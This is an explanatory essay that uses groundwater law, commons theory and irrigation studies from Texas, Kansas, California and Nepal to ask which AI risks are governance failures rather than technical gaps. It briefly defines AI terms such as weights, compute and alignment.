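# When AI risks are governance failures that technical fixes cannot solve

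## What do technical fix, commons and governance failure mean?

A governance failure is a harm that persists because of who may decide, who pays and who enforces, even when people know a remedy that works. If a harm persists because no one yet knows how to prevent or detect it, whatever the rules, it is a technical gap. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about which of the two they face. Much of the vocabulary they use in this debate comes from older work on water, pasture and fisheries.

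Two lawsuits over dry wells in Texas illustrate the difference. A railroad company sank a well near Denison to supply its locomotives. According to the Houston Geological Society's *Stalking the Wild Beast*, the well produced 25,000 gallons a day and dried up a neighbor's household well. The neighbor sued and lost in 1904. The state's highest court reasoned that the movement of groundwater was "so secret, occult, and concealed" that nobody could administer rules about it.

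In 1996 the bottled-water company Ozarka began pumping about 90,000 gallons of groundwater a day in Henderson County, Texas. Three nearby landowners said their wells soon ran low, and they sued. They lost in 1999, when the Texas Supreme Court kept the rule of capture in *Sipriano v. Great Spring Waters of America, Inc.* Under that rule, landowners may pump any amount without owing their neighbors anything, unless they act with malice, willfully waste water or negligently cause the neighbors' land to sink. The court had acknowledged in 1955 that groundwater was no longer a mystery, and it saw compelling reasons to regulate pumping, but it left that job to the legislature.

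The contrast is imperfect because the court also gave a second reason in 1904, that rights for neighbors would hinder farming, mining, railroads and progress generally. Judges with a perfect map of the aquifer might therefore have ruled the same way. Ignorance can hide a governance failure until people learn the facts.

### Two arguments about technical solutions

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) argued that some problems have no technical solution. He took the phrase from Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had concluded that both sides in the nuclear arms race were gaining military power and losing security, and that more science would only make this worse. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in values or morality. To prove that some problems lack one,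 he used the example of tic-tac-toe, where no technique beats an opponent who understands the game. A player who hits the opponent over the head is no longer playing the game.

Hardin's main subject was population. He argued that better wheat and farming the seas would not solve the problem, because a finite world can support only a finite number of people, so growth must stop at some point. Appeals to conscience would fail too, since the people who ignored them would have more children. He proposed instead "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of those affected, with taxes and parking fines as his models. Birth rates have since fallen below replacement level in most rich countries without the coercion he wanted, which weakens his argument about family size, but the class of problems he described does not depend on that example.

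A year later the political scientist Beryl Crowe (1969), in *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, replied that many of the same problems have no current political solution either. Crowe doubted Hardin's assumptions that people could agree on what to value, that coercion would work and that administrators would go on protecting the commons. Crowe described a life cycle in which a public outcry leads to the creation of a regulator, the public loses interest, and the industry gradually gets the regulator to serve its own interests.

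The best-known defense of technical solutions slightly predates Hardin's attack. According to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018), the term "technological fix" was coined in 1965 by Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal center for nuclear research. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) defends such fixes on the grounds that solving a technological problem takes far fewer individual decisions than solving a social one. A social problem exists because many people behave badly from society's point of view, so solving it means persuading many people. A technological fix therefore helps if it removes the social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or if it makes the problem easier to resolve. Safer cars, for example, save lives even if people drive no better.

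Water was one of Weinberg's main cases. The people he called "social engineers" wanted Californians to use less water, or wanted people to stay in the Midwest, where there was plenty. Weinberg thought such persuasion was slow and uncertain, and asked what right an expert had to forbid green lawns if there was an alternative. His alternative was to produce fresh water from the sea in nuclear-powered plants, without depriving anyone else of a share.

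He conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that putting them into effect takes social action. He wrote that technology "will never replace social engineering", but that it gives the social engineer more options and more time.

The two men are closer than their reputations suggest, and much of their disagreement is about demand. A new supply of water can end a shortage if people want roughly as much next year as this year, but if their use grows with the supply, the shortage returns at a higher level of use, as Hardin argued about wheat. Whether use grows this way is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one aquifer to the next. It is also easier to study if the definition of a technical fix leaves out values and attitudes, which are hard to observe. Defined this way, a technical fix is a change in equipment, software or method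 that people make to solve a problem while leaving rules and incentives as they are.

### Why each pumper takes more

Hardin's logic applies only to some resources, depending on two properties. A resource is subtractable if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if it is easy to keep people out. Economists used to work mainly with private goods, which have both properties, and public goods, which have neither. In 1977 the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom treated both properties as matters of degree and added the two categories of goods that have one property but not the other.

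| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people out is hard | Common-pool resource: an aquifer | Public good: a weather forecast |
| Keeping people out is easy | Private good: a loaf of bread | Toll good: a play in a half-empty theater |

A resource is a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and what each user takes leaves less for others. An aquifer is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a government, a company, a village or nobody.

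A small example with invented numbers shows the trouble. Four farmers pump from one aquifer, and each must decide whether to pump an extra load of water this season. The load earns its pumper $100. It also lowers the water table, which adds $160 to the cost of pumping, and all four share that cost equally at $40 each. One farmer's result depends on what the other three do:

| Other farmers who pump extra | Result of holding back | Result of pumping extra |
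|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$60 |
| One | −$40 | +$20 |
| Two | −$80 | −$20 |
| Three | −$120 | −$60 |

In every row the farmer does $60 better by pumping. So all four pump, and each ends up $60 worse off than if nobody had pumped.

More generally, suppose an extra load brings the person who pumps it a benefit *b* and does total damage *c*, shared equally by *n* users. When *b* is between *c*/*n* and *c*, the individual gains by pumping but the group loses. Here that range is $40 to $160. It widens as the group grows because each user's share of the damage shrinks; with forty farmers, the share would be $4. In Hardin's version, a herdsman gains nearly +1 from an extra cow and bears only a fraction of −1 in overgrazing. Taken literally, his numbers leave the group about even, but ruin requires the total damage to exceed the gain.

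Suppose an engineer gives the farmers a sensor that tracks the groundwater level to the inch. They can now see exactly how much they are losing, but the payoffs in the table stay the same. A $70 charge on each extra load would change the payoffs, because pumping would then leave a farmer $10 worse off than holding back, whatever the others did. But collecting the charge requires some way to measure the load, so even this rule depends on equipment.

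### Open access and governed commons

Neither the farmers in this example nor Hardin's herdsmen, whose pasture is "open to all", can make binding promises or punish one another. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on the governance of commons, objected that this is a special case, known as open access. Anyone may use the resource, and no rule limits how much. In a governed commons, a known group of users holds the resource under rules, which it often makes itself. Ostrom documented irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and alpine pastures of this kind, some centuries old. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the error as treating open access as if it were every form of shared ownership.

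"Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" is a fair description of many systems that Ostrom studied. Hardin had pictured private property, taxes and laws, but Ostrom found that the users of these systems wrote and enforced the rules themselves. Texas groundwater under the rule of capture is much closer to open access. Only landowners may drill, but very little limits how much each of them takes.

Ostrom and her successors call such arrangements institutions, meaning the rules people actually follow and whatever monitors and enforces them. An organization is only one part of an institution. If every farmer ignores an agency's pumping limits, those limits are not an institution, even though the agency exists.

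Ostrom at first hoped to find particular rules that went with success, and found none that held from place to place. What the long-lived systems had in common was more general. She published eight such features in 1990 as "design principles":

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Rules about taking fit local conditions and match what users must contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
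4. Those who monitor the resource and its users answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offense.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small governing bodies nest inside larger ones.

These principles are patterns found in commons arrangements that lasted. The irrigators and herders did not work from a list, and the shared features may not be why their arrangements lasted, so other researchers tested the principles on new cases.

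### Who makes the rules

Under centralized regulation, one authority sets and enforces the rules for all users. In south central Texas, for example, a state law capped withdrawals from the Edwards Aquifer and gave the Edwards Aquifer Authority broad power over wells. The Texas Supreme Court upheld that law in 1996.

Under co-management, users write the rules and a government makes them binding. Texas has something close to this in its groundwater conservation districts, local bodies that issue pumping permits under powers from the legislature. In the 1999 case, a concurring judge counted some forty-two districts after fifty years, covering a small part of the state, and remarked, "Not much groundwater management is going on." Districts now manage about 89 percent of the state's groundwater, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, although the rule of capture survives.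 That figure does not measure how much anyone pumps.

Polycentric governance has several centers of authority that are partly independent, partly overlapping, and take account of one another. Agencies that ignore one another are fragmented rather than polycentric. The idea goes back to Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), who wrote about American metropolitan areas where many separate governments and agencies provided public services side by side. Critics considered this chaotic and wanted a single dominant center, an ideal the three called "Gargantua". They replied that separate authorities may still behave as a system if they compete, sign contracts with one another or take their conflicts to a central body. Whether the authorities in a given city did so was, in their view, an empirical question. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, include an overarching set of rules in the definition.

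These labels also depend on scale. The Edwards Aquifer Authority is the only regulator for a farmer above the aquifer, but an official in the state capital sees it as one of many bodies that manage Texas groundwater.

### A few terms from AI

A model is a program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output. Developers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behavior by hand. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run or modify the model. If the developer lets everyone download the weights, it is an open-weight model. Compute means the chips and chip time used to train and run models. Some definitions are broader; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts,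 also counts software and data centers. A benchmark is a standardized test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Garrido-Merchán treats compute, models and benchmarks all as commons, but that claim has to be checked separately for each resource.

The *International AI Safety Report* defines alignment as a model's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It does not specify whether these are the intentions of the developer, the user, a community or society. Getting a model to follow any intention reliably is a technical problem, but choosing the intention is a matter of governance. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) observed in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that AI safety researchers had approached alignment largely as a technical problem, using tools from economic game theory.

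The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains evidence of both kinds of problem. Even developers often struggle to predict how a model will acquire new capabilities or to explain why it behaves as it does, and a new rule would not by itself supply that knowledge. According to the report, developers also bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from their systems, and have limited incentives to pay for measures that would help society withstand the harm. In this respect they are like the farmer who pays $40 of the $160.

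## What stopped overpumping, better equipment or better rules?

Western Kansas has tried both. From about 1990, state and federal agencies helped farmers buy irrigation equipment that wastes less water, without changing the farmers' rights to pump. In 2013, farmers in one small area accepted a binding limit on pumping. All these farmers draw on the High Plains Aquifer, and Kansas keeps unusually complete records of what each well takes, so the two efforts are fairly easy to compare. Pumping fell after the limit took effect. Economists still disagree about how the equipment alone affected pumping.

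### New nozzles under old water rights

Many farmers in western Kansas used to flood their fields, pumping water to one edge and letting it run down the furrows. Later they switched to center pivots, long sprinkler arms that turn around the middle of a field. By 1996 that switch was well under way, and the newer step was to hang the sprinkler heads just above the crop, where less water evaporates or blows away. Irrigation efficiency, the share of applied water that the crop uses, is usually estimated at about 70% for flooding, 85% for center pivots and 90% for pivots with dropped nozzles. Public programs paid up to 75% of the cost of new equipment.

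*Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?* (Pfeiffer and Lin, 2010) used records of the equipment, crops and water pumped at about 20,000 wells in each year from 1996 to 2005. For the same crops on the same acreage, a well that fed a center pivot pumped about 15 acre-feet a year less than one that fed a flooded field. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, and the average well pumped 129 of them a year.) With dropped nozzles, the difference was only 11 acre-feet, so the nozzles added no saving. But corn growers with either kind of pivot planted about 26 more acres of corn than those who flooded their fields, and corn needs a lot of water. When Pfeiffer and Lin included such changes in crops and acreage, the more efficient systems were associated with more total pumping.

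This comparison cannot show cause, because farmers who bought the nozzles may already have been planning to grow more corn. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore used the subsidy money allocated to each county as an instrument, meaning something that affects pumping only by changing how many farmers adopt the nozzles. With this method, too, they found that the nozzles led to more corn, more soybeans and more pumping. A 1% increase in the share of acres under dropped nozzles raised pumping per farmed acre by 1.7%, compared with the same increase in ordinary pivots.

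The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Pfeiffer and Lin calculate that, in an average county, converting about 3,300 acres increased pumping by about 8,800 acre-feet, or nearly 2.7 acre-feet per converted acre. The average irrigated acre in their county data received only about 0.9 acre-feet in total. They also assume that agencies did not send more money to counties where pumping would have risen anyway. They controlled for changes in the water table and for the amount of farmland, but could not test that assumption directly with their data. In the journal version, which has the same title, Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014) still concluded that the new equipment had increased pumping, but attributed the increase only "in part" to changes in crops.

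### Where the saved water goes

Suppose a farmer has the right to pump 100 units of water a year and grows a crop that needs 70. If the farmer floods the field, only 70% of the water reaches the crop, so the farmer has to pump all 100 units. With equipment that is 90% efficient, the same crop takes about 78 units (70 ÷ 0.9), which frees 22. If the right stays at 100, the farmer can use those 22 units on another field or a thirstier crop and pump as much as before. If a rule lowers the limit to 80, the crop still gets enough, because 80 × 0.9 is 72. A farmer who floods under that limit would get only 56 units to the crop, 14 fewer than it needs.

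Most of the Kansas conversions in these years raised efficiency by less, from 85% with ordinary pivots to 90% with dropped nozzles. In the example, that lowers the pumping need from about 82 units to 78, a saving that a little extra corn would use up.

Economists call this rebound, the share of a technical gain that users use to do more of the activity. A farmer who uses 11 of the 22 freed units elsewhere has a rebound of 50%. Pfeiffer and Lin put the figure for Kansas at over 100%, so pumping rose. That could not happen in the example, where the farmer already uses the whole right, but real rights in Kansas leave room to pump more. In *Does Flexibility Save Water?*, a talk from the second half of 2026, Kansas State University economist Cameron-Harp reports that the average holder is allowed to pump 376 acre-feet a year but pumps 167.

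The aquifer's gain also depends on where the wasted water used to go. Some evaporates, and some runs off or soaks down past the roots and may return to the aquifer. The table continues the example for the two extremes.

| | Pumped | Reaches the crop | Aquifer's net loss if no wasted water returns | Aquifer's net loss if all of it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding, limit of 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
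| Dropped nozzles, limit of 100, same crop | 78 | 70 | 78 | 70 |
| Dropped nozzles, limit of 100, all of it used | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Flooding, limit of 80 | 80 | 56 | 80 | 56 |
| Dropped nozzles, limit of 80 | 80 | 72 | 80 | 72 |

If all the wasted water returns to the aquifer, the nozzles save nothing even when the farmer waters only the original crop. Under the lower limit, metered pumping falls by 20 units, but the aquifer's annual loss rises from 70 units to 72.

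*The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, a 2018 paper in *Science* by Grafton, Williams and colleagues, argued that governments often overlook the fact that water lost from one farm may supply someone else. An efficient farm can therefore take water from its neighbors without pumping any more. The researchers called for a cap on extractions and for water accounts that cover the whole basin. The last column of the table shows why a cap alone may not be enough. Their examples, which three of the researchers summarize in Atlas of Science's *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, include subsidized drip irrigation in Morocco that reduced the flow of water back into aquifers that were already shrinking. Along the Snake River in Idaho, decades of more efficient irrigation cut the recharge of the connected aquifer by about 30%, according to Policy Forum.

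The dropped nozzles used in Kansas mainly reduce evaporation and drift. Water lost that way would not have returned to the aquifer, so a farmer who pumped less because of the nozzles would have reduced the aquifer's net loss. With flooding, some of the water the crop misses soaks into the ground. Pfeiffer and Lin measured pumping, not the net loss, so if much of that water did reach the aquifer, the switch away from flooding did more harm than their figures show.

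### Did the nozzles really raise pumping?

The evidence for a large rebound in Kansas has weakened. *Rebound Effects of New Irrigation Technologies* (Li and Zhao, 2018) also found that pumping rose after farmers there adopted low-pressure nozzles, but only moderately. About half of the increase came from irrigating more land and growing crops that need more water, and the other half came from heavier watering.

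Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025), in *Efficiency and Water Use*, then challenged the usual way of measuring such effects. Farmers adopt new equipment in different years, and their water use keeps changing for some time afterwards. The standard method, two-way fixed effects, partly compares new adopters with earlier ones. If the earlier adopters are still cutting back, the new adopters can seem to be pumping more when they are not. Cameron-Harp and Hendricks showed that this method gives the wrong sign for the effect on withdrawals. Using a more suitable method, they found no significant evidence that efficiency had increased withdrawals.

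*A Clean SWEEP?* (Picciotto, 2025) suggests that this problem may affect both earlier Kansas findings. The 2010 estimate from county subsidies used a different method, but the effect it found is implausibly large, so it does little to defend them.

Picciotto studied a California program that pays for efficient irrigation. More farmers apply than the program can fund, so Picciotto compared those who got money with similar applicants who did not. On average, the money changed neither their crops nor their water use. Farmers who installed drip lines or other micro-irrigation consumed less water, but those who spent the money on other things consumed more, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Farmers with access to surface water also showed a rebound effect, switching to crops that need more water. Picciotto attributes this to California's rules on water rights, which give these farmers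 a reason to use their full share.

Efficient irrigation doesn't always backfire, but the studies suggest that a subsidy alone is an unreliable way to reduce pumping, because the outcome depends on what else farmers can do with the water.

### The Sheridan 6 limit

Sheridan 6 is a 99-square-mile area in northwest Kansas where water levels had dropped by as much as 30 feet since 1980. Between 2008 and 2011 its irrigators worked out a plan to pump less. In 2012 the legislature passed a law under which such plans can become binding if a local groundwater district proposes the limits and the state's chief engineer approves them. This is co-management as described in the previous section.

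*Unlocking aquifer sustainability through irrigator-driven groundwater conservation* (Orduña Alegría, Zipper and colleagues, 2024) describes the terms. From 2013 each irrigator could pump 55 inches of water over five years for every eligible acre, about 20% less than the area had been using. Irrigators could spread this over the five years as they liked and pool it across their wells. Every irrigator has a meter and must report every two weeks, and the state assumes that anyone who fails to report has pumped the yearly maximum. An irrigator who exceeds the five-year limit by less than 4 acre-feet pays $1,000 a day. One who exceeds it by more loses all use of the water rights for two years, and officials lock the meters for that period.

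Orduña Alegría and colleagues found that pumping was about 25% lower in 2013–2022 than in 2002–2012 under similar weather. They report that the aquifer's decline slowed by about 65%, although their averages, 1.4 feet a year before and 0.6 feet after, give 57%. Either figure matters more than the drop in pumping because it is based on the water level, which also reflects any change in how much water soaks back into the ground.

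Farmers managed this mostly without giving up land or corn. *Quantifying irrigation adaptation strategies in response to stakeholder-driven groundwater management* (Deines, Kendall and colleagues, 2019) combined well records with satellite maps of fields and crops, and traced 72% of the saving to more efficient irrigation and 19% to crops that need less water. Most of the rest came from irrigating fewer acres. More efficient irrigation meant putting less water on the same crop. Farmers did this partly with new equipment, but also by scheduling watering around soil moisture measurements and planting corn less densely.

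Two other groups of economists compared Sheridan 6 with nearby wells that the limit didn't cover. *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance* (Drysdale and Hendricks, 2018) used wells 2 to 5 miles from the boundary. *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) used wells within 3 miles and followed them for longer.

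| Estimate | Years under the limit | Compared with | Fall in pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drysdale and Hendricks | 2013–2016 | Wells 2 to 5 miles outside | 26% |
| Deines and colleagues | 2013–2017 | A statistical forecast of use without the limit | 31% |
| Lambert and colleagues | 2013–2017 | Wells within 3 miles | 24% |
| Lambert and colleagues | 2018–2022 | The same wells, by then under a looser limit | 12% |

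The 31% figure is the outlier, and Deines and colleagues lowered it to 25% in a later paper. So different methods give about a quarter for the first five years.

The drop to 12% in the second period came with little change in Sheridan 6's own pumping. Its farmers pumped 64 inches per eligible acre in the five years before the limit, 43 in the first period and 45 in the second. Their neighbors pumped 58, 55 and 53 inches over the same periods. Lambert and colleagues think the gap narrowed because of the neighbors' own limit and a new rule that let Sheridan 6 farmers carry up to 5 unused inches into the second period.

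A bigger puzzle is that farmers used 43 inches when they were allowed 55. Lambert and colleagues infer that the limit never really constrained the area as a whole. It was still relevant, because 55 inches was well below the 64 that farmers had pumped before, and some may have hit their own limit while others had water to spare. Lambert and colleagues suggest that fear of strict enforcement may have made farmers overcautious at first. Saving some water for a drought also makes sense under a five-year limit.

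### What Sheridan 6 did not settle

Bill Golden, an economist at Kansas State University, had predicted that farmers under the limit would lose money, but he later told K-State Research and Extension (2023) that this did not happen. The evidence on income is thin, however. Orduña Alegría and colleagues report that corn growers inside Sheridan 6 had 33% more cash flow than their neighbors, which appears to be a gain per inch of water. *Is Irrigation Water Use Efficiency Important* (Golden, Rudnick and colleagues, 2025) lists $36 an inch inside the area and $27 outside, a third more, but $375 and $360 an acre, only 4% more. Both comparisons rest on 20 reports from inside the area and 11 from outside, and Golden and colleagues warn that this is not a statistically valid sample.

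The farmers' choices are better evidence that the limit did not hurt them badly. They voted twice to renew it, and in 2018 they kept it at 55 inches when they could have loosened it to 66.

The aquifer is still falling. Lambert and colleagues estimate that the water level would hold steady if farmers pumped about 15,500 acre-feet a year, roughly two-thirds of what the limit allows, but neither renewal lowered the limit. Orduña Alegría and colleagues expect the decline to speed up again somewhat, because less water will eventually flow into the area from below the fields and from the surrounding aquifer. They think the cut could add 25 to 35 years to the aquifer's useful life, though the estimate is very uncertain.

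Attempts to copy Sheridan 6 have had mixed results, and Orduña Alegría and colleagues count only one other area with a statistically significant reduction. The surrounding district adopted its own limits in 2018, but water use did not change significantly. In the area next to Sheridan 6, the new limit was 76 inches over five years. Farmers there had pumped about 55 inches in the previous five, so most had to change very little to comply.

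Wichita County, further south, did much better after its limit began in 2021, with an estimated reduction of 39.5%. Some farmers there had already committed to large cuts through voluntary agreements, which covered 9,433 irrigated acres and required a 29% reduction in their first seven years (AgManager.info, 2025). It is hard to tell how much of the county's result comes from the binding limit and how much from farmers who were ready to save water anyway. The same doubt applies to Sheridan 6, whose irrigators designed their own limit.

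### A market in the Mojave Desert

In southern California, a court created a different kind of limit. Farmers in the Mojave Desert grew alfalfa, pistachios and stone fruit with groundwater they could pump almost without restriction, and the water table fell 30 feet between 1964 and 1990. A lawsuit that began in 1990 ended in 1996 with a cap on total pumping that tightened over time. Each user received a permanent share of the total, based on past use, and could sell or lease it to other users above the aquifer, including cities.

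The market covered only part of the aquifer. In some places its boundary followed the edge of a water agency's territory, which ran along old survey lines, and in others it followed the edge of a river's drainage area. Neither has much to do with what lies underground. Ayres, Meng and Plantinga (2019), in *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?*, could therefore compare farmland just inside the market with farmland just outside it that sat above the same aquifer and had similar groundwater. Land prices are a useful measure because they reflect what buyers expect to earn from the water now and in the future.

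Farmland just inside the market was worth 220% more than farmland just outside. When Ayres and colleagues drew false boundaries elsewhere, they found no such jump. They did find a gap about a third that size in land values from the late 1970s, but it was not statistically significant. They suggest that owners may have expected a market after earlier attempts to set one up, but the land inside may also have been somewhat better to begin with.

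Ayres and colleagues scaled up their results from the boundary and estimated a gain of $350 million for farmland. They added a rougher estimate of $72 million to $131 million for cities, for a total of $422 million to $481 million. Setting up the market cost $40 million, so it was probably worth having even if the estimate is seriously wrong, at least for landowners and cities as a whole.

The design limits what the study can show about equipment and rules. The water table is at the same height just inside and just outside the boundary, so the comparison misses whatever landowners gained from a fuller aquifer. Ayres and colleagues used other evidence for that, including water levels that began to recover once the restrictions took effect. They could not exactly separate the effect of the cap from that of trading, though they calculate that trading accounts for at most 39% of the benefit.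 The comparison also does not show whether a market works better than a limit like the one in Sheridan 6, because land outside the boundary had no limit. It measures wealth rather than farm revenue, which fell in the area after the court's decision, and some of the gain in wealth came from selling water rights to cities.

After the restrictions began, landowners just outside the boundary drilled more wells than those inside. Some of the water that the market saved was probably flowing to these neighbors, who had no limit on pumping.

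### Why the two worked together

In Kansas, equipment and rules each did more when the other was in place. If the farmer with 100 units installs new nozzles but the limit stays the same, 22 units are free for growing more corn. If the limit drops and the farmer keeps the old nozzles, the crop runs short of water. In Sheridan 6, farmers cut pumping by about a quarter and kept nearly all their corn yield because they had a reason to use less water and the means to do it.

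Li and Zhao found that the rebound from efficient nozzles was generally larger for farmers with larger water rights, who had more room to expand. For rights between 100 and 500 acre-feet, the range that covers most of them, they calculated that a 10% cut would shrink the rebound by about 15%. A lack of better nozzles was not why Kansas farmers kept pumping too much, but the limit on pumping did depend on meters, which 99% of the larger wells in the district around Sheridan 6 had by 2010.

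A pumping limit may change behavior without being lowered. Under an ordinary Kansas water right, any unused allotment expires each December, so a farmer gains nothing by leaving water in the ground. Since 2012, farmers have been able to swap five annual allotments for a single five-year budget, with no required cut. Cameron-Harp studied 753 groups of water rights whose owners did this and found that they pumped about 12.5% less than owners of similar rights nearby. They irrigated as much land as before, with less water per acre. Since these farmers volunteered, and their use was already falling slowly, the true effect could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. They probably pumped less because they could now save unused water for a dry year. But they can also pump very heavily in a drought, so Cameron-Harp recommends adding a yearly ceiling where pumping affects streams.

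Prices can have a similar effect, though the full effect may take years to appear. Bruno, Jessoe and Hanemann (2023) followed farms that faced a large, lasting increase in groundwater prices. The farms saved twice as much water in the fifth year as in the first.

Cameron-Harp's work with Hendricks did much to weaken the case for a rebound in Kansas, but Cameron-Harp still concludes that a technology subsidy does not count as a conservation policy unless something also limits total pumping. Kansas districts are now deciding how far to act on that. A 2023 law required them to submit plans by July 2026 for every area where the aquifer has 50 years or less of useful life left. A district can choose binding limits, five-year budgets, equipment subsidies or some mixture, and if it submits no plan, the chief engineer may write one for it.

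## Did local, central or shared control of water work best?

Irrigators wrote the Sheridan 6 pumping limit, and the state of Kansas enforces it. In other places, farmers run an irrigation system on their own, or a government agency runs it. Researchers have studied these arrangements for decades and have not found one that works best everywhere. In Nepal, farmers ran canals better than government engineers did. On large aquifers, most attempts to limit pumping have failed, whether by governments or by local bodies. The exceptions mostly had few users, a second source of water, or a government that badly needed to succeed.

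### Farmers and engineers on Nepal's canals

Farmers built and ran most of Nepal's older irrigation canals. The government later added others, largely with foreign money, and put its own officials in charge. *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital to Outperform Agency Managed* describes how Ostrom and her colleagues compared the two kinds from 1989 on. They began with 135 existing case studies and visited 80 canals to fill gaps in them. John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which paid for the visits, worried that farmers' canals might look better only because they were smaller. The team therefore added some larger farmer-run canals and some smaller government ones, and the farmer-run canals still performed better.

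The data eventually covered 183 farmer-run systems and 48 agency-run ones. One of the most telling measures is whether water reaches farmers at the tail end of the canal, who get only what those nearer the river leave them. These farmers had a sufficient and predictable supply in 53% of the farmer-run systems and 11% of the agency-run ones.

Wai Fung Lam, a member of the team, made the most systematic comparison. As Regmi recounts in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, Lam combined many variables into three indices of farm productivity, water delivery and the canal's physical condition. Farmer-run systems did better on all three, by statistically significant margins. They had higher yields and higher cropping intensity (the number of crops grown on the land in a year). Their farmers also followed the rules more often and trusted one another more.

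The agencies had better equipment, including steel gates and cement-lined canals. Systems with fully lined canals did well because less water leaked away before reaching the end of the canal. But systems with permanent headworks, the structures that divert water from the river into the canal, did worse than those with makeshift ones.

Ostrom's explanation is bargaining power. Farmers have to rebuild traditional headworks often, and those at the head of the canal need the tail-end farmers' labor to do it, so the tail-end farmers can insist on a fair share of the water. Once an agency installs permanent headworks, the head-end farmers no longer need that labor, and they soak their own fields before letting water pass. Fees could have given the tail-end farmers some leverage, but agencies did not collect them consistently or spend them on the canal whose farmers had paid them. Ostrom thought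 that engineers could build modern headworks without this effect if they first found out who held which rights and duties.

A US-funded project at Chiregad went wrong in this way. Five farmer-run systems had supplied five villages with enough water. The government replaced them with one new system that had permanent headworks and lined canals, and appointed a committee of users that included none of the farmers who had managed the old systems. Afterward, only three of the villages got water reliably.

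These comparisons cannot prove that farmer control caused the better results, because nobody assigned canals to farmers or agencies at random. An agency may have built where farmers had failed to organize. A farmer-run canal that collapses may disappear before a researcher can count it, while a failing government canal stays in government records. Ostrom's team controlled for size and slope, which accounts for only some of these differences.

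Regmi's own fieldwork in Chitwan, a lowland district, shows how much the river affects results. Farmers on its east–west rivers have flat land and water all year, while those on the north–south rivers have steep channels, landslides and seasonal flows. The farmers on the north–south rivers followed their rules more closely but had worse harvests and canals. Judging governance by the harvest would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

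Still, the results fit what is known about incentives. Regmi describes agency officials with tiny budgets who impose one simple rule on farmers with very different needs and then neglect to enforce it. *Rules and collective action* (Bastakoti and Shivakoti, 2011) also found stronger enforcement in farmer-managed systems, where the users had written the rules.

### Nineteen canals over fourteen years

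A project in the Indrawati River basin tried to improve the canals of 19 small farmer-run systems while leaving the farmers in control. Ratajczyk (2018) describes it as an experiment in which farmers took part in the planning, design and construction. Lam and Ostrom compared the same systems in 1985, 1991 and 1999, which let them separate the first effects of the new works from the lasting ones.

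Lam and Ostrom used qualitative comparative analysis because 19 cases are too few for ordinary statistics when several causes may depend on one another. The researcher records which conditions are present in each case, then looks for combinations that go with a good outcome. Suppose canals do well with both fines and regular joint maintenance, but badly with only one. Comparing combinations would find this pattern, which a search for the single best condition could miss. Small samples are a problem for this method too, because five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and 19 canals leave at least 13 of them without an example.

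Many systems worked better soon after the construction, but some of the improvement had faded by 1999. It lasted mainly where farmers kept working together on maintenance and had rules and leaders to support that work, which construction could not provide. A canal needs labor every year because channels fill with silt and floods damage intakes, and someone has to organize that labor. *Designing Effective Intervention for Irrigation Management* (Lam, Ostrom and colleagues, 2005) concludes that technological fixes alone are unlikely to improve irrigation, and that a project can succeed only if it helps develop robust local institutions.

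The farmers had chosen to take part, so they may have been better organized than most, and farmers who would have refused might not get the same results. This matters less when comparing the 19 groups with each other, since all of them had volunteered and only some kept their gains. But the groups may have differed in other ways, such as having richer land or a river that was easier to manage. The study is therefore stronger evidence that construction alone was not enough than that any particular approach works.

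### Why governments rarely control wells

Molle and Closas concluded in *Why is state-centered groundwater governance largely ineffective?* that governments had mostly failed to control pumping, even where the law gave them ample powers. They drew on about 1,200 documents and correspondence with 40 specialists. Groundwater seems to need government control more than canals do, because a canal has one intake and neighbors can see each other's water, while an aquifer may have thousands of private wells behind fences.

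The simplest reason is that there are too many wells to inspect. In Guanajuato, Mexico, the water agency can carry out 280 to 320 inspections a year, and there are about 20,000 wells. If inspectors picked wells at random, they would visit each one about once in 67 years. If illegal pumping earned a farmer $1,000 a year, the fine would have to exceed about $67,000 to make it unprofitable on average, even if every inspection caught the offense. Other places also had few inspectors. One Moroccan agency had two agents for tens of thousands of wells, and four guards covered 550,000 hectares above the Western Mancha aquifer in Spain.

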